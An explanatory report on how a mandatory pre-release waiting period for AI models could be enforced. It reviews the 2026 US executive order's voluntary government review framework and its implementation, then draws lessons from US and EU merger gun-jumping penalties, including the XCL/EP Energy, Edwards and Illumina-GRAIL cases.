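# Enforcing a waiting period before an AI model's release

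## What is a pre-release hold, and is any developer bound by one?

A pre-release hold is a period in which a government examines an AI model and the developer may not release it. Supporters want officials to have time to study the most capable models before everyone else gets access. They grew more concerned in 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, warned that its Mythos model was adept at finding software flaws. Malicious hackers could use that skill to attack critical computer networks, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Merger law has a similar rule. Companies that plan a large merger must notify the authorities and wait before they combine, and they face fines if they combine early.

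No US law appears to impose a pre-release hold on AI developers. The federal government instead runs a voluntary review programme, which President Donald Trump ordered in June 2026. OpenAI has delayed one general launch at the government's request.

### A 30-day hold, broken on day 10

Suppose a law did impose a 30-day hold. A developer notifies the government of a new model on day 0 and must then wait until day 30 to release it. Officials use the time to test the model, for example on how well it can break into computer systems. On day 10 the developer releases the model anyway, breaching the hold with 20 days still to run. The government now has two separate problems: a developer that has broken the rule and a model that is already in use.

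The options for dealing with the model on day 11 depend on how it was released. If it is hosted, users reach it over the internet on servers the developer controls, so the developer can withdraw access quickly. Anthropic did so in June 2026, when a Commerce Department directive barred foreign nationals from two of its models. Quartz (2026) reported that the company had roughly 90 minutes' notice and no workable way to sort users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. Withdrawing access stops further use but does not undo what has already happened (a user who obtained attack code on day 10 still has it on day 11).

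An open-weight release is different because the developer cannot undo it. The developer publishes the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, and anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model on machines the developer doesn't own and can't reach. If the developer releases the weights ten days into a 30-day hold and takes down the download page on day 11, existing copies will keep working and spreading. The government will still have had only ten of the 30 days it wanted with the model before the public got it.

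### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The closest thing to a hold in current US policy is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the classified process to decide which models count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help officials select those partners.

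A 30-day hold sets a minimum wait before release, whereas the order's 30 days are a maximum period of government access. If the developer in the example had given the government its model on day 0 and released it on day 10, the government would have had ten days of access, which fits the order's wording of "up to 30 days".

The period also counts back from the developer's own planned date for release to trusted partners, a group the order does not define. Just Security's legal essay *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* interprets the order as giving access first to the government, then to selected partners for a time the order does not limit, and only then, perhaps, to the public. It argues that press accounts, which often describe a review before *public* release, are probably misreading the order. Skadden's law firm note *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early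 Government Access* (2026) also places the government's engagement before release to trusted partners. According to Just Security, officials first planned on 90 days but reduced the period to 30 to soften the industry's scepticism.

Section 3(c) rules out compulsion under the order by providing that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models.

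A developer that releases early, or never takes part, breaks no legal duty under the order. The order contains no penalty for early release and gives no agency the power to seek one. Trump could not simply have added a penalty, either. A Just Security essay points out that the order invokes no statute, and it predicts that courts would quickly block a permit system without a statute behind it. Section 5(c) also denies everyone, including developers, a right enforceable against the United States, which suggests that a developer whose review ran past day 30 could not sue based on the order alone.

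Early release may still carry legal risk, because Section 5(a) leaves intact the powers that agencies hold under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of these powers, export control, against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. A developer might also bind itself by contract when it joins the framework, but outsiders cannot check whether any has because the White House has kept the framework secret.

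### How the administration has carried out the order

OpenAI announced within days that it would comply with the order, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026). Its next model, GPT-5.6, was ready before the framework. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026), citing Axios, reports that the White House then cleared a wide release after technical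 testing and talks with OpenAI executives. General release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites sources who said that staff went through it with companies the next day and that the administration decided to show it only to those taking part. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things that outsiders could not establish.

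The public knows the framework's contents only from unnamed sources briefed on the White House meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to their release form as possible. This makes sense for testing, but it also means that a review begins when the commercial pressure to launch is greatest.

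The framework reportedly excludes open models, although the order does not, since it defines a covered model by its cyber capability. If the reporting is right, the government's review leaves out the one kind of release that nobody can reverse, and the developer in the example could publish its weights on day 10, or on day 0, without breaking even a voluntary commitment.

Developers of closed models have gone along with the reviews so far. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government access to its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In September Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at its "critical" level of cyber capability. He said the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it" (Axios, 2026, *Altman raises stakes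 on government scrutiny as AI advances*).

None of these accounts describes a developer releasing a model before the government had finished its review. This is weak evidence of compliance, because the accounts cover only a handful of launches and the government does not publish when reviews begin and end, so outsiders could miss an early release. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models covered by the June directive, came out before the framework existed, so their release did not depart from it.

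It is harder to say whether developers feel free to refuse. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary published on 26 June by the US think tank FAI, repeats its writer's argument, made when Trump signed the order, that the order really set up a de facto involuntary preapproval regime, and takes the later treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, makes the case at greater length, noting that OpenAI accepted a "request" two weeks after watching the Commerce Department force a rival's models off the market. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its limited release as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position, but also said that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

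The launches are consistent with either explanation. Just Security suggests a further motive, which is that leading developers gain from a partnership that lets them help decide who gets early access to the strongest models. For enforcement, the dominant motive matters less than the fact that informal pressure lacks what a penalty needs: a fixed period, a defined breach, and consequences that a developer can know in advance. Such pressure may work well on a company that expects to need the government's goodwill for its next model, but much less well on one that doesn't.

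The administration has also tried to control which other governments see a model early. Bloomberg reported in September that it had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until US authorities judged them secure, which kept the models from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The UK's AI minister announced in October that the institute would have pre-release access after all, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) describes the original instruction as a request. Neither account mentions a legal basis for it, and without a statute it is hard to distinguish an order from a request.

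American testing capacity is modest by comparison. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, now known as CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has had no permanent head since its last director resigned after a few months. These figures come from an Associated Press report, América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. A binding hold would give such a body a deadline, and the value of 30 days with a model depends on how much testing officials can do in that time.

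Later policy has moved towards audits rather than waiting periods. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord in which the companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and review by a board committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). None of these four commitments requires a wait before release. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and Trump called it "morally binding". At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement summarised in Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI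 accord on Thursday*.

### Holds, conditional bans and orders against one model

Public debate often runs together three restrictions that would treat the developer in the example quite differently.

A hold starts and ends automatically, and nobody has to show that the model is dangerous. On day 30 the developer may release the model even if officials have not finished, unless officials have obtained a further order by then. Proving a breach mostly requires comparing two dates, if everyone agrees on what counts as a release. No US law seems to impose a hold on AI models, and Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes that the country has no single, comprehensive federal AI law.

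A conditional ban forbids release until the developer has met some requirement, such as passing a government test or obtaining a licence. Day 30 has no special meaning under such a ban, because the wait could last five days or five years, and the developer bears the delay if the government is slow. To prove a breach on day 10, the authority must show that the developer had not met the condition, which is easy if the condition is a certificate and much harder if it is a general standard of safety. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a bill of this type, which would require Energy Department reviews of advanced AI systems. Roll Call (2026) contrasts it with Trump's voluntary order. Some Chinese and EU rules already attach conditions to release.

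An order against one dangerous model involves no notice or waiting period. The developer may release the model on day 0, and the restriction begins only when the government acts. To act, the government needs both a legal power and a reason to think this particular model is dangerous. If officials find that reason only after the developer has published the weights, the order comes too late to keep the model out of circulation. This is the only one of the three restrictions that US developers have faced, because the Commerce Department could use existing export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. No law yet gives the department a power designed for this purpose, but a bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let it suspend or restrict a model that it judged an imminent catastrophic risk.

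## How does US merger law fine companies that jump the gun?

The US rule against merging too early comes from the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR Act). Companies file merger notices with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. Lawyers call it gun-jumping when a buyer takes control before the required waiting period ends.

Congress introduced the waiting period because completed mergers had proved hard to undo. According to the Department of Justice's *Unopposed Motion and Memorandum of the United States* (2025), officials often used to learn of harmful mergers only after they had closed, when the only option was to sue to break up the merged company. That company usually had a reason to prolong the case. Years often passed before a ruling, and by then an effective remedy was often impossible.

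Under the Act (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*), the wait normally lasts 30 days from the day the agencies receive both companies' filings. Before it runs out, either agency can ask for more information and extend the wait for up to 30 days after the companies answer. Any further extension needs a court order. The agencies can also end the wait early.

Officials can make companies wait without showing that their merger is harmful, which makes the Act a close model for a pre-release hold. The government can still challenge the merger after the wait ends, so the end of the wait is not an approval.

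### The penalty clause

Under the Act's enforcement clause, 15 U.S.C. 18a(g)(1), any person who fails to comply is liable for a civil penalty, up to a fixed maximum "for each day during which such person is in violation". A "person" can be a company, and the clause also covers its officers, directors and partners, so in principle executives could have to pay as individuals. Both buyers and sellers can be fined, because both must file and wait.

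The clause still gives the maximum as $10,000 a day, but inflation adjustments have since raised it. In 2016 the FTC raised the maximum by 150 per cent to $40,000, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Raises Maximum Potential Hart-Scott-Rodino Civil Penalties to $40,000 per Day* (2016). Since 17 January 2025 it has been $53,088, which applies to any penalty assessed after that date, even for an older violation. The government's online copy of federal regulations, eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025), still showed that amount in July 2026.

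The maximum fine would normally have risen again in early 2026, but the law bases each year's increase on consumer prices from the previous October. A government shutdown prevented officials from producing the October 2025 figures, and the law provides no other method. In April, White House budget director Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep their 2025 amounts. A Labor Department notice in the Federal Register (2026) recorded the same cancellation in May.

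The penalty clause does not define the first and last day of a violation, so the number of days depends on the underlying duty. The Act forbids a buyer to acquire a company until both sides have filed and the waiting period has expired. A buyer that takes control on the day it signs the contract is therefore in violation from that day, even if nobody has filed and the 30-day wait has not begun. The violation continues for as long as the buyer keeps what it was not yet allowed to acquire. Akin Gump's note treats each of those days as a separate violation.

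Neither agency can impose the fine itself, so the United States has to bring a civil suit in federal court, where a judge can set any amount up to the maximum. Most of the cases described below settled. Customers and competitors cannot sue over a breach of the Act, even if it harmed them, according to a government statement published in the Federal Register.

A second paragraph of the clause gives courts powers besides fines, but only where a company has substantially failed to file or to answer a request for information. The court may order the company to comply, must extend the waiting period until the company has substantially complied, and may grant "other equitable relief", which can include an injunction. A company that files properly but takes control too early appears to fall outside this paragraph. The government can still ask a court to block the merger, but it must allege that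 the merger would break antitrust law.

Neither paragraph mentions surrender of profits, which would take away whatever the company gained by moving early. The maximum fine depends only on the number of days and the number of liable parties. For ten days of gun-jumping, it is about $531,000 per party, whether the company made $50 million in that time or nothing.

### XCL, Verdun and EP Energy

A case against three oil producers illustrates early control. On 26 July 2021 Verdun Oil agreed to buy EP Energy for about $1.4 billion. XCL Resources, which was under common management with Verdun, would take over and pay for EP's Utah operations. The companies filed the required notices, but according to the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Equitable Relief* (2025), they broke the law by transferring control over much of EP's business as soon as they had signed.

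The contract barred EP from starting any operation expected to cost more than $250,000 without a buyer's approval. The limit was low for an oil producer and made no exception for ordinary business. EP also sought approval for smaller purchases, such as gauges, and for hiring field staff.

The buyers began using their new powers on the afternoon of the signing, when XCL, at an EP executive's request, approved an instruction to "Shut down all currently planned fracs until after the close". Fracs are operations that fracture rock so that oil can flow into a well. XCL then changed EP's site designs and its choice of suppliers, and EP's employees were in effect reporting to their counterparts at XCL.

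EP had sold more oil than it could deliver without the new wells. The companies had foreseen the shortage, and the merger agreement made the buyers bear its cost. When EP ran short in September and October 2021, XCL, its direct competitor, supplied EP's customers and discussed deliveries with them, sometimes without EP. In Texas, Verdun noticed that some of EP's contracts had below-market prices and told EP to raise those prices in the next round, which EP did. EP also sent XCL and Verdun daily reports on its production and sales.

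The HSR rules can apply before a deal closes, because they cover a buyer that gains "beneficial ownership" of a business. Officials assess this case by case. Signs of it include controlling ordinary business decisions, taking on or rejecting contracts, receiving competitively sensitive information and sharing in gains and losses. The government alleged all of these against the oil companies. Less complete steps towards a merger can be much harder to classify.

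The buyers had insisted on early control. In negotiations, XCL executives refused to give up the approval rights and argued that the deposit more than covered the potential damage from 60 days of delayed production. The deposit addressed the risk to EP if the merger fell through, but it did not help EP's customers or the FTC, which was supposed to be reviewing two independent companies.

After its review, the FTC alleged that the deal could raise crude oil costs for refiners around Salt Lake City, because XCL and EP were two of four significant producers in Utah's Uinta Basin. To settle the FTC's concerns, the companies agreed to sell all of EP's Utah operations to another producer, Crescent Energy. XCL had therefore spent three months directing a business that it could not keep.

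### Why the count ended after 94 days

The government counted 94 days of violation, from 26 July to 27 October 2021 inclusive. XCL let EP resume drilling in mid-August, after the companies realised that the FTC would investigate. But the violation continued because the buyers kept their approval rights, still received EP's data and still dealt with its customers.

On 27 October the companies amended their contract so that EP could run its ordinary business without the buyers' consent. At around the same time they stopped coordinating on supply and prices. The violation was the buyers' control of EP before the waiting period was over, so it ended when EP regained that control. The buyers did not have to abandon the merger or restart the process, but they still had to wait for the period to end.

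The companies waited until 25 March 2022, when the FTC accepted the agreement to sell the Utah operations and ended the waiting period. They closed the deal five days later. Clearance came 243 days after signing. The buyers held early control for 94 of those days and complied for the other 149. If they had kept control for all 243 days, the maximum fine for each liable party would have risen from about $4.9 million to about $12.6 million.

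### From the maximum fine to the settlement

The maximum was $51,744 a day when the government filed its complaint on 7 January 2025. The increase to $53,088, announced in the Federal Register (2025), took effect ten days later. For each liable party, the calculation is:

94 days × $51,744 = $4,863,936

This comes to about $14.6 million for three companies, or about $9.7 million if XCL and Verdun count as a single party, as the settlement treated them for payment. Under the Department of Justice's *[Proposed] Final Judgment* (2025), XCL and Verdun would together pay $2,842,188.50 and EP would pay the same, for a total of $5,684,377.

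The companies agreed to pay 39 per cent of the maximum for three parties, or 58 per cent of the maximum for two. The total was about 0.4 per cent of the deal's value. The government said in the Federal Register that it accepted less than the maximum partly because the companies were willing to settle and avoid a long investigation and lawsuit. It gave no formula for the reduction.

The settlement also restricts the companies' conduct in future mergers for ten years after a court enters the judgment. During the waiting period for any merger that requires notification, they may not hand over control of the business, require approval for ordinary spending, delay ordinary sales or development, or share sensitive information about competing products beyond what normal merger preparation requires. A buyer may still require the seller to keep running its business in the ordinary way.

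Each company must also appoint an antitrust compliance officer, train its managers, report to the government every year and let officials inspect its records. Breaking these terms could put a company in contempt of court. The companies agreed that the government would need to prove a breach only on the balance of probabilities, and that they would repay its legal costs if it succeeded. These terms give the government stronger tools against a second offence than the penalty clause gave it against the first.

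The companies settled without admitting a violation, so no court has ruled on the allegations. In May 2025, the government asked the court to enter the judgment. The Department of Justice's case page, *U.S. v. XCL Resources Holdings, LLC, et al* (2025), lists that request but no entered judgment.

### Other cases

The XCL settlement set a record for gun-jumping penalties, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Gibson Dunn Discusses Record Gun Jumping Penalty Secured by FTC* (2025). A few months earlier, in 2024, Legends Hospitality, which serves sports and entertainment venues, settled gun-jumping allegations with the Justice Department for $3.5 million.

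A larger fine followed in July 2026, against companies that had not filed at all. Edwards Lifesciences, a medical-device maker, had bought JC Medical from Genesis MedTech in July 2024. The authorities alleged that the two sides had deliberately structured the $115 million deal to avoid the HSR Act, according to A&O Shearman's *DOJ And FTC Extract Record $12 Million In Civil Penalties* (2026). Edwards agreed to pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million. Cooley's *FTC Secures Record $12 Million Penalty for HSR Violation* (2026) describes the total as the largest penalty ever for failing to file.

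According to Steptoe's *Below the Threshold, Not Above the Law*, Edwards allegedly feared that a filing would delay the JC Medical deal while it was also negotiating to buy JenaValve, JC Medical's only US competitor for a particular type of heart-valve device. The FTC later obtained a preliminary injunction against the JenaValve purchase. Cooley's lawyers think the case over the missing filing grew out of the FTC's investigation of that purchase. If so, the FTC found the violation because Edwards tried to buy a second company in the same field.

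The settlement with Edwards, like the one with the oil companies, imposes obligations in addition to a fine. Edwards must notify the FTC before certain acquisitions for five years and maintain an antitrust compliance programme, according to Business Law Today's *A Cautionary Tale*. The fine on Genesis also confirms that sellers can be fined. In *FTC Secures $12 Million in Penalties for Alleged HSR Violation* (2026), Jones Day expects the FTC to seek penalties from both sides when it thinks both were to blame.

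The Edwards settlement was about 10 per cent of the deal's price, compared with 0.4 per cent for the XCL settlement. A daily maximum makes such differences likely because it ignores the value of the deal. A full year of violation at the current rate would cost each party up to $19.4 million, which is large relative to a $115 million purchase but small relative to one worth tens of billions, such as a major technology merger.

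Companies do not always get a discount. In an older case, the payroll company ADP filed, waited and closed its deal, but left required internal documents out of its filing. The FTC found out from competitors' complaints. According to FindLaw's *Recent Penalties for HSR Non-Compliance*, ADP's fine equalled the maximum for the whole period from the acquisition until it recertified its filing and handed over the documents. It got no discount because its search for the documents had been wholly inadequate.

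### The power to stop

ADP could end its violation by correcting its filing, and the oil companies could end theirs by changing their contract. A daily fine gives an offender a reason to stop now rather than next month if it can take a step like these, because stopping sooner means a smaller fine. If no such step is available, the fine keeps growing but gives the offender no further reason to act differently.

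Companies can end a violation more easily than they can repair the damage. The amended contract restored EP's independence, but it did not make up for the oil EP had been unable to deliver that autumn, and XCL and Verdun still knew their competitor's prices. The government still stopped counting on 27 October, because the daily fine covers only the days of the violation, even if its effects last longer.

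For the developer that breaks a 30-day hold on day 10, the result would depend on how it had released the model. Withdrawing a hosted model on day 11 would end the count of days in violation almost at once. If the developer left it online for the remaining 20 days, a fine at the HSR rate would reach at most about $1.06 million for each liable party. After an open-weight release, the developer could not regain control of the copies the way EP did with its wells.

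## Do gun-jumping fines deter companies?

Gun-jumping fines probably deter most companies from openly completing a merger while officials are reviewing it. But Illumina, a US maker of DNA-sequencing machines, did so in 2021 even though it expected a very large fine, and in the end it paid nothing. It is much harder to tell whether fines stop companies from quietly taking control of the other company during the review, because officials don't know how many breaches they miss.

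### How large a fine has to be

The standard test comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. The fine therefore deters when:

chance of paying × fine > gain from the breach

Suppose early control of a competitor is worth $50 million to a buyer, and the buyer thinks it has a one in four chance of paying a fine. A $100 million fine would cost it $25 million on average, so it would still break the rule. The fine would have to exceed $200 million for the expected cost to outweigh the gain.

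A company that breaches the waiting period pays a fine only if officials discover the breach, bring a case and win it, and any appeal fails. If officials discover half of all breaches, take half of those to court and always win, the chance of paying is one in four. Becker pointed out that a government can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining each of them more. This works only if the law allows the higher fine and the offender can afford it.

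Another rule bases the fine on the harm rather than the gain. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell divide the harm by the chance that the offender will have to pay. If the buyer's early control does $20 million of harm and the buyer has a one in four chance of having to pay, the fine is $80 million. The buyer then pays $20 million on average, and still goes ahead because it gains $50 million. Under this rule, that is the right result because the buyer gains more than others lose.

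The harm rule fits a waiting period badly. Officials make companies wait because they do not yet know how much harm a merger would do, so they cannot base the fine on that harm. They also want every company to wait, including those that would gain a great deal by not waiting, so the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it has to exceed the company's gain.

US daily fines can fail this test even when the company is certain to pay, because 30 days at the HSR maximum comes to only about $1.6 million for each party. The formula leaves out other deterrents that are hard to measure. A company may need the same officials to approve its next merger, and a public breach may upset customers or investors.

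### Fines based on turnover

The European Union ties the maximum fine to the size of the company. Article 7 of its Merger Regulation forbids companies to carry out a merger before clearance, a rule known as the standstill obligation. Under Article 14, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual sales for breaching this rule, whether intentionally or negligently. The Commission imposes the fine itself, whereas the US agencies have to ask a court. The company can appeal to the EU courts.

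A company with annual sales of $10 billion therefore risks a fine of up to $1 billion. At the HSR daily rate, a single party would have to stay in violation for more than 50 years to owe that much. The EU maximum also rises with the company's sales, so it needs no inflation adjustments.

The 10 per cent cap is the same whether early control lasts a day or a year, so a company that already expects the maximum fine has no further reason to stop. Article 15 partly addresses this with periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each working day that a company disobeys certain Commission orders. Because the cap is based on turnover, it also keeps fines small for a young company with valuable technology but few sales.

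The Commission usually fines below the cap. Before 2023 it had never imposed the full 10 per cent for gun-jumping, according to Cisnal de Ugarte and Fleischer's *EU Illumina-Grail Fine Cools Cos.' Merger Control Approach* (2023). In 2018 it fined Altice, a telecommunications group, €124.5 million over its purchase of PT Portugal. Altice had acted much like the oil companies in the XCL settlement. Its contract let it veto some of PT Portugal's ordinary business decisions, it gave instructions on a marketing campaign, and it received sensitive commercial information before clearance. The EU courts later reduced the fine to about €115 million but upheld most of the Commission's case.

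Wolters Kluwer's *EC Imposes Unprecedented Fines on Illumina and Grail for Gun Jumping* also lists earlier fines of €20 million against the salmon farmer Marine Harvest and €28 million against the camera maker Canon. Canon was fined a year after Altice, but it had carried out its deal in 2016, before Altice was fined, so its case does not show that the Altice fine failed to deter.

The Commission has continued to bring such cases. In July 2025 it formally accused Vivendi, a French media group, of taking control of the publisher Lagardère before notifying the deal and receiving approval. The accusation was preliminary, and Vivendi could contest it before any decision on a fine.

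### Illumina buys GRAIL during the review

GRAIL, a US company, develops blood tests that look for many types of cancer at once. GRAIL and its competitors run their tests on machines made by Illumina, which founded GRAIL and later spun it off. In September 2020, Illumina agreed to buy GRAIL back for about $8 billion. Regulators feared that Illumina would then raise prices for GRAIL's competitors or restrict their supplies.

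GRAIL had no sales anywhere, so the deal fell below the EU and national thresholds for merger review. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), the Commission received a complaint about the deal and invited national authorities to refer it. France did so, and five other countries joined the request. The Commission accepted the case on 19 April 2021, and the standstill obligation then applied. Illumina went to court nine days later. In a press release, it accused the Commission of having "reversed decades of merger policy" by claiming the power to review the deal.

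The FTC was also trying to block the merger. It had asked a US court to stop the companies from closing while it pursued its case, and Illumina had agreed to a temporary order. In May 2021 the FTC withdrew the request. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Transcript of Telephonic Rulings of the Court on 220 Matter* (2024), the judge explained that the FTC saw no need for an injunction because the EU standstill already prevented the merger. The FTC thus gave up a court order, which a judge could enforce through contempt, and relied on a foreign duty backed mainly by a fine.

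The Commission opened an in-depth investigation on 22 July 2021. On 18 August, while the investigation was still under way, Illumina announced that it had completed the purchase. Illumina expected the Commission to seek a fine of 10 per cent of its turnover, according to MedTech Dive, but its chief executive, Francis deSouza, told investors that the deal would save lives.

Illumina now owned GRAIL but promised to run it as a separate business during the review. The Commission thought this promise inadequate and imposed binding measures on 29 October. These kept the companies apart, restricted the information they could share and made GRAIL prepare for a possible sale, according to the European Commission's *Commission decision withdrawing decisions in cases M.10188* (2024).

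The Commission prohibited the merger in September 2022. On 12 July 2023, almost 23 months after the deal closed, it fined Illumina about €432 million (around $480 million) and GRAIL €1,000. GRAIL's fine was symbolic because the Commission had never before fined a takeover target for gun-jumping. In October 2023, it ordered Illumina to divest GRAIL.

### The fine against the break-up fee

The Commission found that Illumina had breached the standstill obligation knowingly and intentionally. Illumina had compared the risk of a fine with the break-up fee it would owe if the takeover failed, according to the Commission's announcement, reproduced in Risk & Compliance's *Illumina and GRAIL fined for implementing their acquisition without prior merger control* (2023). It had also considered the profits it might make by closing early, even if it later had to sell GRAIL.

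Norton Rose Fulbright's *Did Illumina know the record gun jumping penalty was coming* cites a company proxy statement, a document for shareholders, which suggests that Illumina had made this comparison. The law firm adds that Illumina later set aside $453 million for the fine. This shows that Illumina eventually took the risk seriously, but not what the directors expected when they voted.

MedTech Dive reported that if the deal had not closed by 20 December 2021, Illumina would have had to pay GRAIL a $300 million termination fee and invest another $300 million in the company. Illumina was already paying GRAIL $35 million a month.

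By Becker's test, if Illumina's only gain had been avoiding the $300 million termination fee, a $480 million fine would have deterred it only if it thought its chance of paying was above about 62 per cent. If avoiding the $300 million investment also counts as a gain, the total rises to $600 million, and even a fine it was certain to pay would have been too small. The $600 million figure is probably too high, since an investment in GRAIL could have kept some of its value. But neither calculation includes what Illumina hoped to earn from owning GRAIL.

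The fine probably looked smaller when Illumina closed the deal in August 2021 than it turned out to be. The cap depends on sales in the business year before the Commission's decision, and Illumina's sales grew between the closing and the fine. Its 2020 sales were about $3.2 billion, which would have capped the fine near $320 million. At that size, avoiding the termination fee would alone have justified closing unless the directors thought the chance of being fined was above 90 per cent.

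Illumina might have avoided this choice. Pavers and Road Builders Benefit Funds, a shareholder, sued the directors on the company's behalf. Its *Verified Amended Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2025) alleges that the merger contract allowed the two companies to agree on a later deadline, and that the board records the shareholder obtained contain no sign that the directors tried to get one. The Commission had also paused its review on 11 August because the companies had not supplied essential information. If these allegations are right, Illumina was partly responsible for the time pressure.

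According to board minutes quoted in the complaint, deSouza recommended closing without the Commission's approval because "waiting for approval would risk termination of the transaction". Pavers and Road Builders Benefit Funds also allege that the board raised the insurance protecting directors and officers personally from $150 million to $300 million, while dropping cover that would have protected the company. If so, the people who made the decision had arranged to bear little of its cost, and a corporate fine deters less when shareholders pay it instead of executives.

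The directors deny any wrongdoing, and no court had ruled on the allegations when Illumina described the litigation in August 2026. They had asked the court to dismiss this suit and two related ones, according to Illumina's *Form 8-K* (2026).

The cap also limited the Commission, which wanted a fine large enough to discourage other companies but could not go above 10 per cent. A&O Shearman's *European Commission's record gun-jumping fine on Illumina serves as warning* suggests, based on the announcement, that the Commission first arrived at a higher amount. A higher maximum might have changed the directors' decision, but not if they expected the courts to cancel any fine.

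### Why Illumina did not have to pay

On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that the Commission should not have accepted the case, because national authorities could not refer a merger they had no power to review under their own law. The court stressed that companies must be able to easily tell whether a planned deal needs review and which authority would review it.

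Three days later the Commission accepted that it had lacked jurisdiction and withdrew six decisions, including the fine, the ban on the merger and the order to dispose of GRAIL. The judgment meant that neither company had to pay, according to Norton Rose Fulbright (2024).

The ruling weakens the case as evidence that a company may deliberately breach a standstill and accept even a very large fine. Illumina closed the deal knowing that the Commission considered this illegal, but it had argued from the start that the standstill did not apply to it, and it turned out to be right. A company that was certain the duty was valid might have waited.

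In the Delaware lawsuits, the directors argue that they cannot have broken a law that never applied to the deal. The shareholders reply that the later judgment is irrelevant, because the directors should be judged by what they knew when they voted. Deterrence also depends on what the directors believed at the time. If they thought they had a good chance of winning in court, they expected to pay a smaller fine, whether or not they thought they were doing wrong.

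Cancelling the fine did not return Illumina to its earlier position. It had spun off GRAIL on 24 June 2024, ten weeks before the judgment, keeping 14.5 per cent of the shares. The shareholders say Illumina had put $3.09 billion in cash into GRAIL between the closing and the spin-off, and that GRAIL's valuation had fallen from $8 billion to $2.74 billion. Some of this loss came from ordinary business risk, which Illumina would also have taken in an approved merger. Still, it would have avoided much of the loss if it had waited and the Commission had blocked the deal. The total loss was several times the fine, so a company that studied the case might be deterred by the cost of owning a business it could not use.

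A developer that publicly released an AI model during a hold would resemble Illumina more than the oil companies, because officials would learn of the release almost at once. Its best chance of avoiding a fine would be to persuade a court that the hold did not cover its model or that the agency had no power to impose the hold. Any fine would therefore be less effective if the rules were unclear about which models they covered.

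### What a small number of cases can mean

A&O Shearman describes Illumina's merger as the only one intentionally completed during a Commission review. The Commission receives several hundred merger notifications a year, so such open breaches are extremely rare. Fines are one possible reason. Another is that most companies expect clearance within weeks and have little to gain by completing a deal early. Banks, investors and the other party to the deal may also refuse to take part in an unlawful purchase.

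Hidden breaches are harder to assess, because the number of prosecutions depends on both the number of violations and the share that officials find. In a year with 1,000 mergers, officials would bring ten cases if 1 per cent of buyers took control early and all were caught. They would also bring ten if 20 per cent did so and one in twenty was caught. The public record would look the same in both situations, even though fines would be working well in the first and badly in the second.

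Officials are more likely to find a breach if the company has notified its merger, because it must give them the contract and they may notice a clause that hands over control too early. If a company never files, they have nothing to examine. Competitors' complaints exposed the payroll company ADP's missing documents, and a later merger investigation may have exposed Edwards' failure to file. Such discoveries depend on luck, which suggests that officials miss other cases, but we can't tell how many.

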